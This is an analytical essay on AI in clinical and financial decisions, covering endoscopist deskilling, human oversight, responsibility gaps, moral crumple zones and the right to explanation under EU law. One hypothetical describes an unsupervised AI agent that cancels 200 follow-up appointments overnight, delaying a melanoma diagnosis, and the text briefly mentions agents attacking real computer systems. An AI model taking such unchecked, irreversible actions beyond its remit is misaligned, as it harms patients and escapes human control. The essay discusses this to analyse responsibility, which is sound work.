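Even a doctor who can catch errors today may get worse at it if she uses AI every day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors there had started using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, but only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the months after.

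The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI.

This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are rarer in younger people. The fall remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

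In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, a lower rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues think this supports their view, because it suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But the low rate would also fit a change in the patients or the workload that affected all the examinations.

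A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%.

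Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it might be a loss of attention rather than skill. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes that study as reassuring, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study, so deskilling is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is still weak.

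### When a human check is worth something

Hospitals often answer doubts about an opaque model by saying that a doctor checks its output. Whether this check gives anyone a better reason to believe the output depends on how often the doctor approves wrong outputs.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor approves 855 of the 900 right outputs and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 945 outputs she approves, 90.5% are right, half a percentage point more than the model's 90% without her. If she approved only 30 of the wrong outputs, 96.6% of the approved ones would be right. If she approved right and wrong outputs equally often, her approval would be no evidence that an output is right. People might still be justified in believing the approved outputs, but because of the model's record, not because she checked them.

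Schmidt and Blatt distinguish the reliability of a computer from the reliability of the person and the computer together. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the computer alone was about 87.5% reliable, and the person and the computer together were 82.6% reliable. A patient would have been wrong to believe a CORA answer more firmly because a doctor had the final say, at least on questions like those in the study. Schemmer and colleagues note that if nobody can tell a system's errors from its correct answers, the most accurate policy is to always follow either the person or the system, whichever is better on average.

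Good rates may not be enough for justification either. Karnatak and colleagues point out that measures of behaviour don't distinguish someone who accepts a correct answer because she examined the evidence from someone who accepts it merely because the interface made it look convincing. A strict reliabilist may reply that this doesn't matter as long as she is usually right. But a person who relies on convincing presentation will be right only while the answers presented convincingly are true, and CORA's citations show how a false answer can be presented convincingly.

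It is unfair to blame a doctor for missing an error in an AI's output that she had no way to detect, even if she gave the final approval. She may be at fault for agreeing to check the output when she knew she couldn't detect its errors, but that is a different fault, and the hospital that gave her the job may share it.

Someone who follows wrong AI advice isn't necessarily careless just because she could have done the task alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, about half the people without AI found the right ingredient on the questions that the AI got wrong, but only 8% of those who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation did. Similarly, doctors gave 23 correct answers before they saw wrong advice with a convincing citation, and changed 15 of them afterwards. Whether these doctors were careless depends on whether a competent doctor with the same passages and the same amount of time would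 have noticed that the passages didn't support CORA's answer.

A hospital could count how many AI errors its doctors catch by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into a safe test of their ordinary work. If most of them miss a certain kind of error, it is hard to justify blaming one doctor for missing it, and the hospital shouldn't tell patients that a doctor's check protects them from it.

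## Moral responsibility for outputs nobody foresaw

A doctor who misses an error in a model's output has a good excuse if most doctors would have missed it, and everyone else involved may have one as well. Suppose the model gives a mole a 1% chance of being a melanoma, the dermatologist leaves it alone, and a year later the patient learns that she has cancer that has spread. The developer tested the model, the hospital bought a product with good results, and the dermatologist followed a score that is nearly always right. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being morally responsible for it.

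Two conditions matter most for moral responsibility. The control condition requires a person to have had enough control over what happened. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel does not meet it. The epistemic condition requires the person to have known, or to have been in a position where they should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle controls her hand but doesn't know what she is injecting. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), note that standard theories usually also require the person to have caused the outcome and acted intentionally.

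"Responsible" can also mean several things. A person is blameworthy if she did wrong without a good excuse, so that others may fairly resent it. She is answerable if others may properly ask for her reasons, and liable if she has to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life owes the patient an explanation but deserves no blame. Parents may have to pay for a window their child broke, even if they did nothing wrong.

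### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adapting to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The makers may even be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time. But it learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors on the way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

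1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over the machine.
2. Learning machines follow rules that they pick up from data or experience. No programmer wrote these rules, and nobody can fully check them.
3. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or control what such a machine does in a particular case.
4. Often the operator can't either, because the machine has more information than she does, works too fast, or replaces an expert who isn't available.
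5. The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible.
6. So for some of the harm that these machines cause, nobody is responsible.
7. Society will not give these machines up, so it has to find some way to deal with the gap.

Matthias leaves the fifth step mostly implicit, and Oimann and Tollon spell it out.

A harm can also be nobody's responsibility without creating a responsibility gap. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, nobody is responsible and nobody thinks that somebody should be. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between the strong intuition that someone bears a certain amount of responsibility and the smaller amount that the leading theories allow us to assign. On Johannes Himmelreich's account, which Da Silva discusses, a gap arises only when the harm is done by something that is at least minimally an agent,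 and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the 2004 argument covers only one of four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
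| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare office can't explain its decisions because a contractor's software makes them |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

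Opacity matters most in the second gap, which can exist even if the doctor makes the final decision herself and her diagnosis is correct. In the third gap, opacity adds to older problems, such as contractors who keep their methods secret. The fourth gap can arise without opacity or autonomy, since a manager can neglect her duties with any product.

Da Silva objects that treating all four gaps as one problem causes confusion, because solving one may not solve the others. A law that makes officials explain automated decisions could improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame for a crash. That is true, but the gaps can also cause each other. Engineers who don't think it is their job to look for dangers will find fewer of them, and can later say they didn't know about the ones they missed.

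### What opacity adds and what autonomy adds

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) compares two uses of an opaque program that flags possible threats on video. In the first, security staff use the program, and it flags an unarmed man for reasons nobody could have predicted. A guard checks the footage, sees that the man has no weapon, and leaves him alone. In the second, engineers put the program into a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets, and the same error may kill the man before anyone can stop it.

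People can control a machine early, by designing it well, or late, by supervising it. Opacity takes away much of the early control, because it makes errors hard to foresee, and autonomy takes away the late control, because it keeps people from correcting them. For example, a mole checker that follows hand-written rules and books biopsies without asking a doctor is autonomous but not opaque. Its makers could have read the rules and fixed them beforehand, so they have little excuse if it books the wrong biopsies.

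The guard can see for himself that the man is unarmed, but the dermatologist often can't see that a mole with a score of 1% is a melanoma, which is why she uses the model. For her, opacity weakens late control as well. So there can be a responsibility gap even with a system that only displays a number.

Her model's weights also stay the same until the next update, so the manufacturer can test exactly the model that doctors will use. The lift's makers can't do this, because the lift keeps changing after they install it.

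### Choosing a system that one cannot predict

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to use the machine and knew it would sometimes make mistakes. If a man takes a strong sleeping pill and then drives, he is responsible for the crash even if he was asleep when it happened, because he chose to drive after taking the pill. Similarly, ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have found out more, or who should not have acted without knowing more. Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangerous results.

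Matthias mentions this reply in a footnote. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't warn of the dangers, but that this is "a different point" from being responsible for what a lift does on a particular day. In another footnote, he says it doesn't help to know that, say, 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, because this is no guarantee against errors.

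But error rates do help in judging responsibility. In the imaginary clinic that took biopsies above a threshold of 5%, doctors left 800 moles alone, and 8 of them were melanomas. The clinic knew it would miss about 8 melanomas, though not which patients would have them. It therefore can't say that it didn't foresee the harm, and it has to defend its decision to accept those misses rather than carry out 800 more biopsies. If the decision was reasonable, nobody deserves blame for the misses, just as a careful surgeon doesn't deserve blame when a patient dies in an operation with a known death rate. If it was unreasonable, the people who made it are to blame, even though they couldn't have known which patients would be harmed.

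It is harder to assign responsibility for errors that don't show up in the measured rate. Suppose the model is badly calibrated for this clinic's patients, and 48 of the 800 moles are melanomas, 40 more than the measured rate implies. Whether anyone is to blame for those 40 depends on whether someone had a reason to check, such as a warning in the manual.

Not having foreseen an output is a better excuse when nobody had ever thought of its cause, but the excuse weakens as people learn more about how such systems fail. The first engineers whose classifier relied on snow could say they had no reason to expect it. Engineers today know that classifiers often rely on irrelevant features. They may not be able to guess which feature their model relies on, but they can test the model in several hospitals and see whether its results get worse.

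Culpable ignorance therefore makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it, because sometimes everyone has taken reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think the remaining gap is acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument comes close to assuming what it should prove, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. Their objection is stronger for new kinds of system than for mole classifiers, which hospitals can test in trials much as they test drugs.

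### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI is one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent we take an AI system to be. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The other is whether a group can be a responsible agent in its own right, as some philosophers think companies can.

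Small groups can also produce outcomes for which no member seems responsible. Da Silva describes a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a committee votes on a pay cut. The same thing could happen in a hospital where a committee of three will buy a diagnostic model only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| | Is it accurate enough? | Does it suit our patients? | Can our doctors check it? | Should we buy it? |
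|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question gets two votes out of three, so the hospital buys the model, although every member thinks that it shouldn't. If the model harms a patient, each of them can point to a vote against one of the conditions. (They may still be at fault, since any of them could have noticed the odd result and objected before the hospital signed the contract.)

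Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before AI. But the involvement of many people can't fully explain the gaps that arise with AI. A doctor who collects her own photographs, trains her own model and uses it only on her own patients may still be unable to predict or explain the model's errors. When many people are involved, good records can show who did what, but if the model is opaque, even a complete record may not explain why the output was wrong.

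### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that the problem is the opposite of a gap, because too many people are responsible. The argument relies on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He was not negligent, and he could not have foreseen the accident. Most people would agree that he isn't blameworthy, but Kiener holds that he is answerable, on the following principle:

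A person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. This driver fully met that obligation, and the child died anyway. Kiener calls the driver's answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, which is about punishment or compensation rather than explanation.

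To support this principle, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to do something and don't do it, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver can't bring the child back, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened, what precautions he took, and that he takes their loss seriously. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what the driver owes them, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

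David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees. He thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. But the parents have a claim on the driver that they don't have on a witness who saw the accident from the pavement, though she should also be kind and honest with them. This is a reason to doubt that he owes them just kindness and honesty, and not a form of responsibility. Whether he has to answer when the parents ask matters more than whether we call this responsibility.

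When an automated car kills someone, many people meet Kiener's two conditions. In one example, an engineer called Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's answerability doesn't shrink when others are answerable too. The same applies to testers, designers, regulators and executives who contributed.

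Too many people are involved to hold all of them answerable in practice, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people could volunteer to take responsibility. Someone who does so gives others permission to hold her to account, so it isn't unjust when they do.

It also seems possible to choose whom to ask without being arbitrary. Kiener accepts that some people may have a stronger duty to answer than others, and that it may be right to ask them first. A car company's head of safety, for example, had far more influence over the software than any single tester and can find out more about what went wrong. Asking her first isn't unjust to her, as long as the others must also answer if her explanation involves them.

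### Answers when nobody knows the cause

The lorry driver can tell the parents what happened, for instance that the child ran out from behind a parked van, but a developer may have no idea why her model missed a melanoma. Kiener doesn't think this excuses her from answering, because an answer doesn't have to be a detailed causal report. Sometimes it is enough to say "I did my best, but I failed", or to apologise. The developer can also explain how she chose the photographs, what tests she ran and which risks she decided to accept.

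That would give the patient something, but it would be less convincing than the driver's answer. Once the parents know about the van, they can see that more careful driving wouldn't have saved their child. The developer can list the precautions she took, but if nobody knows whether the model missed the melanoma because of a hair, an unusual camera or a lack of similar photographs in the training data, she can't show that the error wasn't due to a precaution she left out. She may sincerely believe that she did her best, but neither she nor the patient has much evidence that it was enough. She also can't honestly promise that the next patient will be safe.

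Opacity can make it unclear who has to answer for an outcome. Kiener exempts people whose mistakes had no effect on it. In another example, a glitch in Dan's settings makes a car speed up. Without the glitch, a fault in Carol's backup system would have made the car speed up anyway. Only Dan has to answer, because Carol's fault had no effect. But applying this exemption requires finding out which fault made the car speed up. When data, settings and a particular photograph interact in a neural network, investigators may never be able to separate their effects.

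A duty to answer after an accident should also require some preparation. Developers who know that patients may demand an explanation should keep test records, save earlier versions of the model, and be willing to investigate failures.

Kiener doubts that we would still need a separate practice of blame if we had a fair system for making people answer. Blame would be appropriate only if their answers revealed a fault. But a patient who has lost her income may want more than an explanation, and Da Silva notes that an explanation doesn't obviously close a culpability gap if people need redress.

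### Examining one's reasons before deciding

Babushkina thinks philosophers of AI focus too much on blame after harm has been done. A person who asks only whether she could be blamed may take a reckless risk and be willing to accept the punishment. A responsible person asks beforehand how to avoid doing harm, so she has a duty to examine whether an AI output is a good reason for what she is about to do.

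On this reasoning, the dermatologist should leave the mole alone only if it is harmless. She can't directly see whether it is, so she has to rely on her reasons for believing so. If her main reason is the model's score of 1%, she has to ask whether that score is a good reason. According to Babushkina, this duty is moral, rational and epistemic at once. One plausible view is that the dermatologist owes it to anyone who could suffer from her decision.

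The dermatologist can't inspect the model, so it isn't obvious what she has to do. Babushkina argues that people in this position should look for other confirmation before they act, or accept that they are taking a chance. That works well for someone deciding whether to adopt an animal that might be a wolf, because he can wait. The dermatologist can't avoid the risk by doing nothing, since leaving the mole alone would harm the patient if the score is wrong. And if she takes a chance, the patient bears most of the risk.

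Her duty must therefore concern things she can find out without looking inside the model. She can ask whether its tests included patients like hers and how often low scores turned out to be wrong. She can check that the photograph is sharp. She may also have information that the model lacks, for example that the mole has doubled in size since spring. If she is still in doubt, she can take a biopsy or see the patient again in a few weeks. A doctor with ten minutes per patient can't study the model's test results each time, so the hospital has to do part of this work for her.

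Babushkina would probably find this too lenient. On the stricter view, a true belief based on such an output is largely a matter of luck, like one based on asking a stranger or tossing a coin, because none of these guarantees the truth. But a biopsy doesn't guarantee it either, since pathologists sometimes disagree. In the first version of the clinic, 99% of the moles with the lowest score were harmless, and coins have no such record. Babushkina is right, however, that a doctor who never asks whether she should believe the score does something wrong even if the mole turns out to be harmless. People who look only at blame for harm will miss this wrong, because no harm occurred.

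### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

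One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the operators had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

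In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the automatic system handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Elish accepts that this was a serious mistake, but two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes, and the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

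Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The pilot is then the only part of the system left to blame.

Operators don't always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. We can't tell from a few famous cases how common these zones are, but we can easily see from them how a hospital could create one. If it makes a doctor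 approve every output of a model whose errors she usually can't detect, her approval does little to protect patients but lets everyone else blame her when the model is wrong.

Such cases won't settle for everyone whether there is a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about whether people are responsible because of facts such as control and knowledge, or because of our practices of holding them responsible. They find that philosophers who believe in the gap start from the facts. On that view, the public is mistaken if it blames a pilot who lacked control. Philosophers who start from our practices have to explain why blaming the pilot is unfitting even if nearly everyone does it.

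### The dermatologist, the hospital and the developer

In the case of the missed melanoma, the dermatologist decided not to take a biopsy, so on Kiener's view she has to answer to the patient. She is blameworthy only if she ignored something a competent colleague would have acted on, such as the patient's remark that the mole had doubled in size. If there was no such sign, blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

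The hospital had more control. It chose the model and the threshold and decided how much time the dermatologist had for each patient. It could also have followed up a sample of low-scoring moles more easily than any single doctor could. It doesn't deserve blame for the 8 expected misses if it had good reasons to accept them, but it may well deserve blame for the other 40. The developer had the most control over the training data and is to blame if it hid a weakness or didn't test for a well-known one.

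The hospital, the dermatologist and the developer may all have done everything that anyone could reasonably ask of them. If so, nobody is blameworthy, and those who think such a harm always calls for blame will say there is a gap. The patient can still ask all three for an answer. It makes sense for her to start with the hospital, because it was treating her and can demand information from the other two.

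### An agent that works through the night

Now suppose the clinic gives an AI agent access to its appointment system and asks it to clear the backlog by morning. The agent works for eight hours without supervision. During that time, it classes follow-up visits for patients with low scores as unnecessary and cancels 200 of them. One patient whose visit it cancelled has a melanoma, and her new appointment comes too late.

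Autonomy matters more than opacity here, because the agent's log may record every step it took, and anyone watching could have stopped it. Matthias had already noted that the creator of such an agent may not learn about a fault until much later. But on this argument, supervision counts as impossible even if the only obstacle is cost. That is a poor excuse for the clinic, which could have paid someone to watch the agent but preferred to save the money. A village with no pathologist is different, because nobody can supply one.

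The clinic also had early control, because it could have had the agent draft changes for staff to approve, or made it unable to cancel anything. The clinic couldn't have predicted this particular mistake, but AI agents have already done much worse, including the attacks on real computer systems that Lindsey describes. Someone who gives an agent wide access and leaves it unsupervised knows it may do something harmful that she hasn't thought of.

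The duty to examine one's reasons changes too, because there is no single output to examine. Suppose the agent takes 500 steps overnight, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a harmful mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A record of 99.9% correct steps therefore isn't a good reason to leave the agent alone all night, even if it may be enough to accept one step. The person in charge has to consider the whole task before starting the agent, especially which actions can't be undone.

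The likely crumple zone is the receptionist who typed the request, or who skimmed the log in the morning and clicked "approve". An article on AIhub warns that talk of autonomous agents helps deflect responsibility and exposes workers to liability. The people who decided what the agent was allowed to do had much more control than the receptionist. If they had allowed it only to draft letters, and it still cancelled appointments because of a flaw that neither they nor the developer had reason to look for, nobody would deserve blame. The clinic and the developer would still owe the patient an answer.

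## What is owed to people judged by opaque systems

The patient whose melanoma the clinic missed can demand an answer because she knows that something went wrong. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she may need an explanation to find out whether anything went wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a right to that explanation. Some also think an explanation isn't enough, because the people who judge her must also listen to her.

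### Why people might have a right to an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) starts from the view that people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat, and if protecting that interest isn't too burdensome. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy". People need to know the rules by which others will judge them so that they can plan their lives, and they need to be able to put their case to whoever decides. Someone who hopes to get a mortgage in three years can prepare only if she knows what lenders look at. If a lender then refuses her because it has confused her with a bankrupt cousin, she can object only if she can find out about the mistake.

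The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid. Someone who dislikes how a tennis club chooses its members can join another club, but few people can manage without a job. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to know which rules and facts led to a decision (a causal explanation) and what is supposed to justify those rules (a normative explanation).

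Seth Lazar argues from the legitimacy of power instead. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary from his research group, MINT Lab, people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and opaque systems may make this impossible. Suppose a tax office uses a secret model to choose whom to audit. Even if the model chooses well and nobody it picks complains, citizens can't tell whether the office is using its power properly. On this argument, the office owes an explanation to the public as well as to the people it audits. Publishing a report on a model might satisfy much of Lazar's requirement, but the woman with the bankrupt cousin still wouldn't know why the lender refused her.

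### Accuracy and the opacity of human decisions

One objection is that people would rather have an accurate decision than an explained one. A patient would probably choose an opaque model that catches her melanoma over a simple, explainable one that misses it. Explanation and accuracy can also conflict in hiring. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a good employee, so any rule precise enough for applicants to check will leave something out.

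This objection works better for medicine than for lending. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, whereas a lender mostly wants to avoid losses and may not mind refusing some good customers. Explanations can also make the final decisions more accurate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, an opaque model wrongly refuses 60 and a simpler model wrongly refuses 80. If explanations allow 30 of the 80 to prove the mistake, 50 wrong refusals remain. If only 10 manage it, 70 remain and the opaque model is still better. So the strength of the objection depends partly on how many people can use their explanations to get mistakes corrected.

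Another objection starts from Peters's point that human minds are opaque too. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report the related criticism that such a right would require more transparency than people now expect from businesses, public bodies or even scientists. If a manager owes a rejected job applicant only a polite letter, it is unclear why a company that uses a model should owe the applicant more.

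It would be unreasonable to require more of a model's owner than of a conscientious official. But people can ask an official further questions, or appeal to a colleague who may see the case differently. If every bank in a country buys the same model, an applicant may get the same wrong answer everywhere. Comparing models with officials could also show that people who make important decisions should explain them better than they do now.

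Some critics would replace the right with other protections. Huang and Grote mention proposals to have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines, or to assess its effects on society, which they attribute to Taylor, who wrote *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. Both protections would probably prevent a lot of harm, but Huang and Grote object that these leave out the individual's agency. A regulator who has confirmed that 95% of a bank's decisions are right can't tell the woman whether the decision about her is one of them.

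### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose the woman earns €30,000 a year and has debts of €4,000. The bank refuses her application and says it would have approved the loan if her income had been €3,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation. Software usually generates one by searching for the smallest change to the application that would make the model approve it. It doesn't need access to the model's inner workings.

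Imagine that the bank's model follows a simple rule, which the woman can't see. It approves a loan if

income − 1.5 × debt ≥ 27,000.

Her result is 30,000 − 6,000 = 24,000, so she is 3,000 short. An extra €3,000 of income would be enough, as would €2,000 less debt, or €1,500 more income and €1,000 less debt. All three explanations are true. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

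The software is supposed to choose the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures it. The change in debt is smaller in euros (2,000 against 3,000), while the change in income is smaller as a percentage (10% against 50%). The bank can therefore influence which change she hears about without saying anything false.

Even a good explanation of this kind may not show her what to do. She could change jobs to earn €3,000 more, and the bank could refuse her again because its real model also counts how long she has been with her employer. Counterfactual explanations often leave out such connections between inputs.

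### What such an explanation lets her challenge

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse helps a person get a better decision next time and assumes that the last decision was sound. Contestability means giving her information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

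Suppose the woman paid off half of her debt last month, but the bank hasn't updated its records. She now owes €2,000, which gives her exactly 27,000, so the bank should have approved the loan. "Had your income been €3,000 higher" still accurately describes how the model treated her application, but it doesn't help her find the mistake. She would see it if the bank told her "Had your debt been €2,000 instead of €4,000". Huang and Grote discuss a similar case and recommend the simpler remedy of showing applicants the data on file and asking them whether it is correct.

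Explanations can also reveal discrimination. Kyle Behm, whose case Vredenburgh discusses, had bipolar disorder and didn't get interviews for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To challenge the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and that the illness didn't matter for the job. Another applicant given the same explanation might have no grounds for a challenge, for instance if her illness had affected her earlier work.

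An explanation that cites race can be enough by itself to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. Even if the extra year is the smaller change by the software's measure, they think he should be able to use the explanation about race to contest the decision. A single explanation will rarely help someone both get a better result next time and claim discrimination, because the first requires knowing what she can change, and discrimination claims usually concern things she can't.

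Ruling out discrimination may also take many explanations. A company might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three protected features, each with one alternative, there are 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

People sometimes need expert knowledge to recognise that an explanation helps them. In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. This pattern is sensible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this condition tend to have too much iron. If he knows these facts about iron, he has a good reason to think that the model is wrong about him.

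A company that wants to avoid complaints can choose the explanations that help people least. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. Vredenburgh had already suggested case workers. The number of questions has to be limited because the answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. In the loan example, two answers (€3,000 more income or €2,000 less debt) reveal that each euro of debt counts one and a half times as much as a euro of income. Case workers also cost money, which would be easier to justify for a refused mortgage than for a refused discount voucher, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

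### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had denied a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good.

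The Court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation. However complex the system, whoever is responsible for the automated decision has to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. A mathematical formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

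According to the Court, it may be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. But the Court also said that the right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and the woman with the outdated debt record shows how a true counterfactual can fail to do this. A national court that takes this purpose seriously should ask whether the explanation would have helped her notice a mistake. She also has a separate right under the GDPR to see her data and make sure it is correct, which would be more useful in her case.

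Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to say more because of a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't decide this for itself and must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and determines how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Leaving the decision to an authority or a court is reasonable, but it requires judges who can assess a scoring system, and the court in Vienna had already needed to appoint an expert.

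This right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Having an employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily exempt a company. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in an earlier case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The EU AI Act's Article 86, *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. The system must be one that the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk, such as one used for credit scoring or hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.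 The dermatologist's patient would usually not have this right, because diagnostic devices normally count as high-risk under a different annex.

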